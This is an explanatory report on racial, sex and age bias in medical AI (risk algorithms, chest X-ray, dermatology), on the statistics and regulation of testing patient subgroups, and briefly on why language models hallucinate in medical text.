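US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Sicker patients usually cost more, but the US health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one person's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000 because they see a doctor less often. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as lower risk, and that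 person may miss out on the extra help.

Testing accuracy by comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not reveal this problem, even if the testers reported results for each group separately. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also looked at patients' health. They estimated that correcting it would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

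They later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (July 2026). Making the algorithm fairer did not reduce its accuracy because the fault lay in the choice of target. The original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere, according to the same paper.

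### Missed disease on chest X-rays

If an X-ray model wrongly reports disease, the patient still sees a doctor, who can correct the mistake. If it wrongly reports that an ill patient is healthy, that patient may wait much longer for treatment or get none. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often this second error happened to different groups. They used three public collections of X-rays:

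| Collection | Hospital | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 |

The researchers trained a neural network on each collection, and another on all three together, to recognise a list of conditions. The network also learned a "no finding" label, which meant that none of the conditions was present. For each group of patients s, they then calculated the underdiagnosis rate:

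P(Ŷ = 1 | s, Y = 0)

Y is 1 if the patient's record shows no finding and 0 if it shows disease, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The formula gives the share of ill patients in the group whom the model classified as healthy. The researchers used the same threshold for all patients.

In Boston, the rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance, but the Stanford results also showed more missed disease in women and younger patients. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. But it included few patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people whose illness its researchers are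 studying, so its results are a weaker guide to ordinary care.

Women made up 48% of the Boston images, so a shortage of data on women cannot easily explain the gap between the sexes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also argued that random error could not explain the results. A model that was less reliable for a group would miss more disease and raise more false alarms. In these experiments, the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the model was erring towards calling those patients healthy.

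### The dispute over the test data

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not show whether the models were biased. They argued that the groups differed in ways that would produce gaps even with an unbiased model, and that the labels were too unreliable to settle the question.

One difference between the groups was how common disease was. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A model will tend to give healthier scores to a group with more healthy people, so using a single threshold for every group will miss more disease in that group and raise fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had taken this same pattern as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. A developer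 can correct for it by adjusting the threshold or rebalancing the training data, because the signs of disease in the image are the same in every group.

Mistakes by doctors are harder to correct. Suppose 100 women in the test set have a disease, but their radiologists recorded 20 of them as healthy. A model that repeats those 20 mistakes gets a perfect score, because the test labels contain them too. A better model that recognises the disease in all 100 is scored as having 20 false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random into training and test images, so both parts contained the same kinds of mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues thought having experts relabel the images was the best remedy, and perhaps the only one.

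Another weakness of the labels in the Boston and Stanford collections was that software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. In one comparison with radiologists, the software's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a further objection, about confounding, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Confounding occurs when a difference that seems to come from one characteristic, such as race, really comes from another, such as age.

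The 2021 article had already answered part of this. It acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases, and considered a model that amplified those biases especially dangerous. It also argued that if a tool misses more disease in a group because the disease is rarer there, the people it misses are still worse off. The article expressed doubts about giving each group its own threshold. The hospital would need to know every patient's group, the right threshold for a small group would be very uncertain, and the number of thresholds would multiply with each characteristic added. Using separate thresholds to equalise missed disease could also create large differences in false alarms.

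Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) checked the labels directly in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, which shares two authors with the 2021 study. A radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The error rate did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group, but it did differ by age. Labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst.

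Faulty software labels may therefore explain part of the age gap, but probably not the gaps by sex and race. But the radiologist saw only the written reports, so this check could not detect disease the original radiologist had missed on the X-ray.

### Which gaps survive a balanced test

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested how much of the racial gap came from differences between the patients. They trained similar models on the Boston and Stanford collections and set one threshold for all patients. Then they resampled the test images so the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The table gives the share of ill patients the models missed before and after this balancing. Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

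| Missed by the model | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, Boston, original test | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Any disease, Boston, balanced test | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Any disease, Stanford, original test | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Any disease, Stanford, balanced test | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston, original test | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston, balanced test | 15% | 18% | 20% |
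| Pleural effusion, Stanford, original test | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford, balanced test | 22% | 20% | 28% |

For disease in general, balancing removed the gap at Stanford and most of it in Boston, so Bernhardt and colleagues were largely right about the racial gap in the "no finding" label. The original gaps also stayed about the same when Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other hospital's X-rays, which again suggests that the gaps came mostly from the mix of patients in the test.

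The gap for pleural effusion remained. At Stanford, the model was worse at distinguishing Black patients with an effusion from those without one, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 in the balanced test, against 0.87 for White patients. In Boston, it missed more effusions in Black patients but also raised fewer false alarms (16%, against 22% for White patients), and the area under the curve was slightly higher for Black patients. A different threshold might close the Boston gap but would not fully close the one at Stanford.

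A balanced test helps to explain a gap between groups, but it doesn't show how the model performs on the mix of patients a hospital treats. Whatever the cause of the gap, on the original Boston images the model missed a quarter of ill Black patients and about a fifth of ill White patients.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. The same Boston figures imply that about 36% of the Black patients and 39% of the White patients whom the model classified as healthy were actually ill. By that measure, the model did slightly better for Black patients, because a smaller share of them were ill. When disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise the rate of missed disease, the rate of false alarms and the reliability of a "healthy" result all at once. Anyone who tests for bias therefore has to decide which error matters most for the tool's purpose.

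### Too few images of dark skin

Some gaps do come from a shortage of data. To measure the problem in dermatology, Daneshjou and colleagues assembled a set of photographs called Diverse Dermatology Images for *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021, published in a journal in 2022). *DDI-CoCo* (2024), a later study based on the same photographs, describes the set as 656 images of 78 skin diseases, with 208 of light skin, 241 of medium skin and 207 of dark skin. A laboratory had examined tissue from every lesion, so the labels were much more reliable than those for the chest X-rays.

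Existing algorithms performed worse on these images than on their developers' own test images. They were less accurate on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. One of the algorithms had been trained on images from the same clinics, so differences between clinics were unlikely to be the main explanation. When Daneshjou and colleagues trained the algorithms further on diverse images, the gap between skin tones shrank, which is good evidence that a lack of such images had helped cause it.

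The study was small, with an average of about eight images per disease, and it covered only a few algorithms because most developers do not share theirs. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, supports the main result. It found that the area under the ROC curve was, on average, a substantial 0.07 lower for darker skin.

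The cause of these differences in accuracy is less certain. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone on Daneshjou's images, and raises the possibility that the mix of diseases matters more when an algorithm moves to a new clinic. It cites earlier evidence that the mix of conditions, rather than demographics, explained differences in a commercial remote dermatology system's errors.

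Unfamiliar diseases can cause large losses of accuracy. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, describes a contest in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each disease) fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set closer to clinical practice. If the mix of diseases is the main cause, collecting more photographs of dark skin showing the same few diseases will do little to improve accuracy.

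Even the measurement of skin tone is open to question. Researchers usually use the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, notes that the scale was never meant to measure skin colour in general and that researchers have questioned how consistently people can apply it.

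### Models can recognise race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained AI models that could predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers looked for a simple explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing bone-density information made little difference, and the models usually still worked with only a ninth of the picture. They even worked on images filtered until no anatomy was recognisable.

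If doctors have often missed a disease in Black patients, a model that can recognise race may learn from their records to report it less often in Black patients than in other patients with the same signs on the X-ray. The radiologist who reviews the result cannot see the cue to race, so cannot tell that the model has used it.

But a model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to detect disease. Researchers usually check by taking a model trained to detect disease, freezing everything except its last layer, and training a new last layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues did this with their Stanford model and obtained areas under the curve of 0.78 to 0.80. They repeated the test with a network trained only on everyday photographs, never on X-rays, and obtained 0.77 to 0.79. A positive result therefore shows only that information about race is available, and Glocker and colleagues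 found no strong evidence that their disease models relied on it.

Race may also be harder to recognise in other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, found that models could predict age and sex at new hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

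### Corrections do not reliably transfer between hospitals

A developer who finds an accuracy gap between patient groups can try to remove it by changing how the model is trained. Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods on chest X-rays, and none did better for the group with the worst results than balancing the training data. The methods that equalised error rates did so by making the model worse for every group.

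Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, had more success in closing these gaps, at least within one hospital. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, and compared error rates by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. Standard models' error rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. When the task was to detect an enlarged heart, for example, the share of missed cases differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several correction methods closed such gaps with little loss in the area under the ROC curve, but for some tasks the fairer models estimated risk less reliably or had a lower F1 score.

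The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate overall in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were often not fairer elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly linked to smaller gaps elsewhere.

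For example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate at its home hospital. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, which opened a gap of about three points. Even a careful subgroup test at the first hospital could not have predicted this gap.

Yang and colleagues found that the best model for use at a new hospital was usually the one whose internal signals contained the least information about age, sex and race, even if another model had a smaller gap at the home hospital. Training methods that removed this information also gave the smallest gaps at new hospitals on average. This is stronger evidence that hidden cues contribute to unequal errors than Gichoya and colleagues had. It does not mean that developers should always remove such information, because some of it is medically relevant.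 Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

Yang and colleagues point out that the FDA does not require developers to validate a clinical AI model on outside data. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a tool's results for each patient group after they start using it, because a model that is fair in one place may not be fair in another.

### Newer imaging models still have gaps

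Developers now often build imaging tools on foundation models, which learn from much larger and more varied collections, but differences between groups remain. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study, tested a model that had learned from images and text together. On the Boston X-rays, the rate at which it declared ill patients healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, because each group had more than 25,000 people or images. But Zhang and colleagues found that the Boston labels are least reliable for patients over 80, which may account for some of it.

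A foundation model can have larger gaps between patient groups than a conventional model. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, a 2023 study, compared the two on 127,118 Stanford X-rays and found that the foundation model's internal signals differed more between men and women and between racial groups. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a June 2026 review, reports that performance on the "no finding" label was 6.8% to 7.8% below the cross-group average for women, and that performance for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below it for Black patients. Performance here is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, so a threshold shift that only traded missed cases for false alarms would not produce these shortfalls.

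The October 2026 systematic review also concludes that studies have repeatedly found such differences in chest X-ray models, and that the differences can be larger for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women. But much of this evidence still comes from the same two archives. The Boston X-rays date from 2011 to 2016 and the Stanford X-rays from 2002 to 2017, so the newest models are tested on old images, with labels that researchers have known to be unreliable since at least 2022. The models are also mostly research systems. Manufacturers could run the same comparisons on their commercial products, but few publish the results.

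## 2021 to 2026: rules for testing patient groups separately

By 2021, researchers had shown that medical AI can miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others, and regulators were starting to write rules to address this. To test for such a gap, someone has to decide which groups to compare, which measure to use, how many patients each group needs and how large a gap is acceptable. The main American and European rules on AI leave most of these decisions to the manufacturer, and none sets a maximum gap. The FDA has proposed a maximum gap for the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and is much older than medical AI.

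### Groups can be equal on one measure and unequal on another

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 10% of the patients are ill, and in group B, 20% are.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 180 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 50% | 69% |
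| Chance that a negative result is right | 98.8% | 97.3% |

The tool sorts the ill from the healthy equally well in both groups, but a doctor can trust a positive result much more in group B, where the disease is more common. If p is the share of patients who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

To bring group A up to 69% without missing more disease, the manufacturer would have to raise specificity in that group to about 95.6%. A better model might achieve that. With the same model, the manufacturer would have to raise the threshold for group A, and the tool would then miss more ill patients in that group.

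The right measure for comparing patient groups depends on what happens after the result. Software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue does most harm when it misses disease, so sensitivity matters most. If a positive result leads to a biopsy, false alarms matter too. A rule that requires performance by subgroup without naming the measure lets the manufacturer report whichever one shows the smallest gap between groups.

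### Small groups need as many patients as large ones

The uncertainty in a measured sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients in the test. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

where s is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of ill patients. If a tool finds 72 of the 100 ill patients in a group, its sensitivity is 72%, with a margin of about 9 points either way. Cutting the margin to 3 points takes about 860 ill patients.

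In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill and 10% belong to the group, a manufacturer that tested patients in the order they arrived would need about 86,000 of them to find 860 ill patients from the group. Searching archives for cases from the group is much cheaper but less reliable.

Adding patients from the majority group does little to make the measured gap between groups more precise. If a tool finds 92% of 900 ill patients in one group and 72% of 100 in another, the gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, nearly all of it from the smaller group. With a million patients in the larger group, the margin would still be almost 9 points.

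The number of groups also matters. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. If a tool worked equally well for everyone and a tester checked each combination at the usual 5% significance level, about two would show a gap by chance. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. A manufacturer who picks the groups after seeing the results can also leave out the ones with gaps. Naming the groups in advance prevents this and allows the tester to correct for the number of comparisons. But the correction requires stronger evidence of each gap, so small groups need even more patients.

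### A small study can hide a gap

Suppose a tool finds 45 of 50 ill patients in one group and 40 of 50 in another. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its margin of error is about 14, so the manufacturer can truthfully report "no significant difference". With 500 ill patients in each group, the same difference would be clearly significant. If a tool passes whenever no significant difference is found, a manufacturer can improve its chances of passing by running a smaller study.

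A regulator can reverse this incentive by making the manufacturer show that the gap is smaller than a set limit. The whole 95% confidence interval for the gap must then fall within the limit, so a small study with a wide interval fails. Someone still has to choose the limit by judging how much extra risk to one group of patients is tolerable, which is not a statistical question.

### The FDA's numbers for pulse oximeters

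A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually at the fingertip, and skin pigment can affect the reading. The FDA warned doctors and patients about this in February 2021. In November 2022 its outside advisers concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin, which put those patients at greater risk. They attributed part of the difference to other factors, such as poor circulation. Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a study needed only ten people, two of them with dark skin, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

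FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) would raise the minimum to 150 healthy volunteers. Researchers lower each volunteer's oxygen level under controlled conditions and compare the oximeter's readings with blood measurements. Under the draft, they would collect at least 3,000 pairs of measurements, spread across oxygen levels from 70% to 100%.

The draft also has researchers match each volunteer's forehead to a shade on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale and sort the volunteers into groups for shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Each group should contain at least a quarter of the volunteers, and at least 40% of each group should be men and at least 40% women. Because matching by eye is subjective, the researchers also measure skin colour with an instrument. At least half of the darkest group should be very dark by that measure, so that a manufacturer cannot fill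 the group with people who barely qualify.

To pass, an oximeter has to meet three criteria:

| What the study compares | Limit |
|---|---|
| Readings with true oxygen levels, for all volunteers (root mean square error) | Below 3 points |
| Average error between any two of the three skin-tone groups | Below 1.5 points when true oxygen is above 85%, below 3.5 points when it is 70% to 85% |
| Average error across a 100-point change in instrument-measured skin colour | The same two limits |

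An oximeter can meet the overall accuracy criterion and still be inaccurate for one group of patients. Suppose its readings are right on average for three-quarters of the volunteers but 3 points too high on average for the quarter with the darkest skin, and they scatter by about 2 points in everyone. Its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, is 2.5 points, so it meets the overall criterion. It fails the comparison between groups because the 3-point difference is twice the limit at oxygen levels above 85%. A doctor might wrongly conclude from such readings that a patient with dark skin does not need oxygen.

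The manufacturer has to show statistically that the oximeter meets each limit. If the measured difference is 1.2 points but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7, the oximeter fails. The draft also tells manufacturers to keep every volunteer and every invalid or missing reading in the analysis. This makes it harder to improve the results by dropping people on whose skin the device is less accurate.

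The test is limited because laboratory volunteers are healthier than the patients who most need an oximeter, and because the draft excludes people with uneven skin tone on the forehead or where the sensor is placed. It was also still only a proposal in April 2026, when FDA's website marked it as a draft.

AI that detects disease would be harder to test this way. Researchers can safely lower a volunteer's blood oxygen and take 20 readings, but to test a cancer detector they must find people who already have cancer, and each patient usually yields only one right or wrong answer. If a tool's true sensitivity is 90% in two groups, its manufacturer would need about 570 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of proving that one group's sensitivity is no more than 5 points below the other's. That number is realistic for diabetic retinopathy or pneumonia, but not for a rare cancer. For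 a rare cancer, a regulator would have to accept a looser limit or wait for data collected after the tool goes on sale.

### The rules that apply to AI

Six sets of rules and recommendations deal with patient groups and AI. Three are voluntary, and the other three bind different people.

| Rule | Who has to act | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine learning practice (2021) | Manufacturers | No | Current |
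| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Manufacturers | No | Draft |
| Section 1557 rule (2024) | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funding | Yes | Mostly in force |
| HTI-1 disclosures (2024) | Developers of certified health-record software | Yes, to keep certification | End on 28 December |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (2024) | Manufacturers of high-risk AI | Yes | Does not yet apply to medical devices |
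| STANDING Together (2024) | People who compile or use health datasets | No | Current |

In October 2021, the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. Under these principles, study participants and data should represent the intended patients, tests should take important subgroups into account, and manufacturers should tell users how the model performs in appropriate subgroups. An international forum of device regulators adopted a version of the principles in January 2025. The principles are sensible, but a manufacturer could satisfy them with almost any choice of groups, measure and sample size.

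FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which also covers attacks on AI models, goes further by recommending that manufacturers write a statistical plan, including a plan for subgroups, before they analyse the results, according to the legal commentary *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* on Mondaq. The guidance also recommends that manufacturers validate the tool on data from sites that did not supply the training data, and that they do not clean the test data.

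All three recommendations make performance gaps between patient groups harder to hide. A plan written in advance stops the manufacturer from later choosing the groups that give the best results. Data from another hospital can reveal that a model has learned patterns specific to one hospital. Cleaning the data could remove blurred scans and incomplete records, which may be more common in some groups than in others. But the appropriate subgroups vary by product, and the draft sets no maximum gap between them.

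The FDA's website still marked this guidance as a draft in March 2026, and it would not be binding even if finalized. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed final FDA guidance on cybersecurity and on planned changes to AI devices, but none on testing patient groups separately. The FDA discussed subgroups again in an August paper on generative AI devices.

Some AI devices could also avoid premarket review. The Congressional Research Service notes that several types of AI radiology software had been considered for exemption from the 510(k) requirement. An exempt manufacturer could still test patient groups separately, but the FDA would not check the plan or the results before the product went on sale.

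### Hospitals must not discriminate through their tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new rule under Section 1557 (Federal Register, 2024). Section 92.210 of the rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools".

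The rule covers far more tools than the FDA regulates. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that the rule applies to any tool that supports clinical decisions, including a triage flowchart. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

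That search can miss serious problems in tools that do not take race as an input. The cost-predicting algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, and a chest X-ray model that can recognise race receives only an image. The general ban on discrimination still covers both tools, but a hospital would find the problem only by comparing results between groups, for which the rule prescribes no method.

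Enforcement is also uncertain. The American College of Radiology told its members that HHS's intentions had become less clear after the department reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban to gender identity. The court did not strike down section 92.210, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirms that the remaining provisions are still in force.

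### The end of the HTI-1 disclosures

A hospital can check a tool for bias more easily if it knows what the developer did. The HTI-1 rule gave hospitals some of that information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, issued it under a programme that certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

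Since January 2025, developers whose certified software includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. The list, often called a "model card", covers who paid for the tool, who it is for, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, adds that developers must describe the training and test data and disclose whether the tool uses demographic data or social factors that affect health. They must also apply risk management to the tool.

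In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping these requirements in a rule called HTI-5. Its summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, removes only 14. The final rule still drops the model cards, and the disclosure and risk-management duties end on 28 December.

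ONC mainly argued that the cards were not useful. In the proposal, it wrote that most clinicians lack the time or technical knowledge to study them, and that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It added that the expected savings had not appeared, and that other technology companies working in health care did not face the same requirement. In the final rule, ONC also argued that the FDA and the non-discrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms, according to Nonalgorithmic. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole, not only its model card provisions, to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

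ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the cuts as a way to give developers more time for hospitals' specific needs and hospitals more products to choose from. Hospitals could get more choice if compliance costs had been keeping small companies out of the market. But more choice is less useful to a hospital that cannot compare the products' results for its own patients.

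Most commenters opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the staff who buy tools and check their safety, not the doctors treating patients. The California Department of Justice (2026) supported this argument with findings from a hospital inquiry it began in 2022. Many hospitals told it that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and could not see how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias remained.

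The California letter also describes a case that an FDA review would probably never have caught, because scheduling software is usually not a medical device. The University of California, San Francisco, had used an algorithm to predict which patients would miss their appointments, so that staff could double-book their slots. The clinic double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others.

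Some evidence suggests that hospitals want the information. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, surveyed its members, and about 90% of the more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. The coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. Its members are more likely than most to care about transparency, so the survey is weak evidence about hospitals in general. The voluntary cards could also support ONC's view that hospitals can get the information without a federal rule, at least if they are large enough to bargain with a vendor.

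ONC was probably right that few clinicians read the cards, but its reliance on other rules is less convincing. Many tools in health-record software are outside the FDA's remit, so the only one of those rules that covers them is the non-discrimination rule. It requires a hospital to find out whether a tool uses race or sex as an input, and the HTI-1 disclosures contained that information. From 28 December, hospitals will have to obtain it by contract or work it out themselves. California argued that if the cards were hard to use, ONC should have improved them.

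HTI-1 set no standard that a tool had to meet, so a developer could disclose a large gap between patient groups and keep its certification. Removing it therefore deprives hospitals of evidence but does not end a test that tools had to pass.

### Europe regulates the data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data that manufacturers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people each system is meant to serve. Manufacturers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

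To compare ethnic groups, a manufacturer needs to know patients' ethnicity, which EU data-protection law treats as sensitive. Article 10 allows manufacturers to process such information if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. Without this exception, a manufacturer could argue that privacy law prevented it from checking for differences between groups.

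However, representative data can still include too few patients from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a representative test with 1,000 ill patients has only 20 from that group. The pulse oximeter draft avoids this problem by asking that at least a quarter of the volunteers come from the darkest-skinned group, whatever its share of the population.

Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the tool performs for specific groups, so a hospital could see the results before buying the product. But manufacturers of medical devices do not have to comply with either article yet. The Act originally set their deadline for August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

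The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024, give more practical advice on data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who compile health datasets. They should record which patients are in the data, which are missing, and how they assigned categories such as ethnicity. The other 11 are for people who use the data, such as AI developers. They should work out which groups are most at risk in the setting where the tool will be used, and test it on those groups.

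Letting developers choose which patient groups to test for each product is better than using a fixed list, because the relevant groups depend on what the product does. Skin tone matters greatly for an AI that examines moles, while accent may matter more for one that listens to consultations. But developers may overlook a group or prefer not to test it. A regulator could combine the two methods by requiring a short list of groups for every product and asking the manufacturer to justify any additions or omissions.

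### Few manufacturers publish the results

Most public information about AI devices in the United States comes from the summaries that accompany FDA authorisations. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020 and found that the summaries for only 17 mentioned considering performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices authorised up to 2023 and found that only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of study participants, which is needed to check whether performance differs by race.

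The later counts by Windecker and colleagues and in the review of commercial radiology products look somewhat better, but they do not establish a trend because each team counted something different. A subgroup can appear in a summary without its results, or with results but no patient count.

Manufacturers may have done more tests than they publish, with the results in documents that the FDA can see but the public cannot. The current rules give them little reason to publish these results. A manufacturer that tests a large group of Black patients and reports a 6-point gap may lose a sale to a competitor that did not test for one.

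## 2022 to 2026: fabricated statements in medical text, and how often they occur

The tests of patient groups described so far count right and wrong answers, which suits a tool that returns a label or a score. OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022 and the chatbot ChatGPT two months later, and hospitals soon began using such models to write medical text. A clinical note can contain dozens of statements, some of which the model may have invented. Researchers have reported hallucination rates in medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such studies. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also counted different things.

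### Why language models make things up

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this process checks whether the finished sentence is true. In a medical note, "penicillin" is a likely continuation of "The patient is allergic to" whether or not the patient has that allergy.

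Models usually get common facts right because their training text repeats them so often, but rare facts are harder. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. In their main example, a model learns what a birthday looks like but can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it produces a plausible date for someone it has no data on.

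The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if it accepts statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues showed that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ (delta) measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. For a birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| ÷ |E| is tiny, and ordinary training keeps δ small. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones sorts half the statements incorrectly, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

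A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In medicine, a detail from a single case report may appear in only one document, whereas the usual dose of paracetamol appears in a great many.

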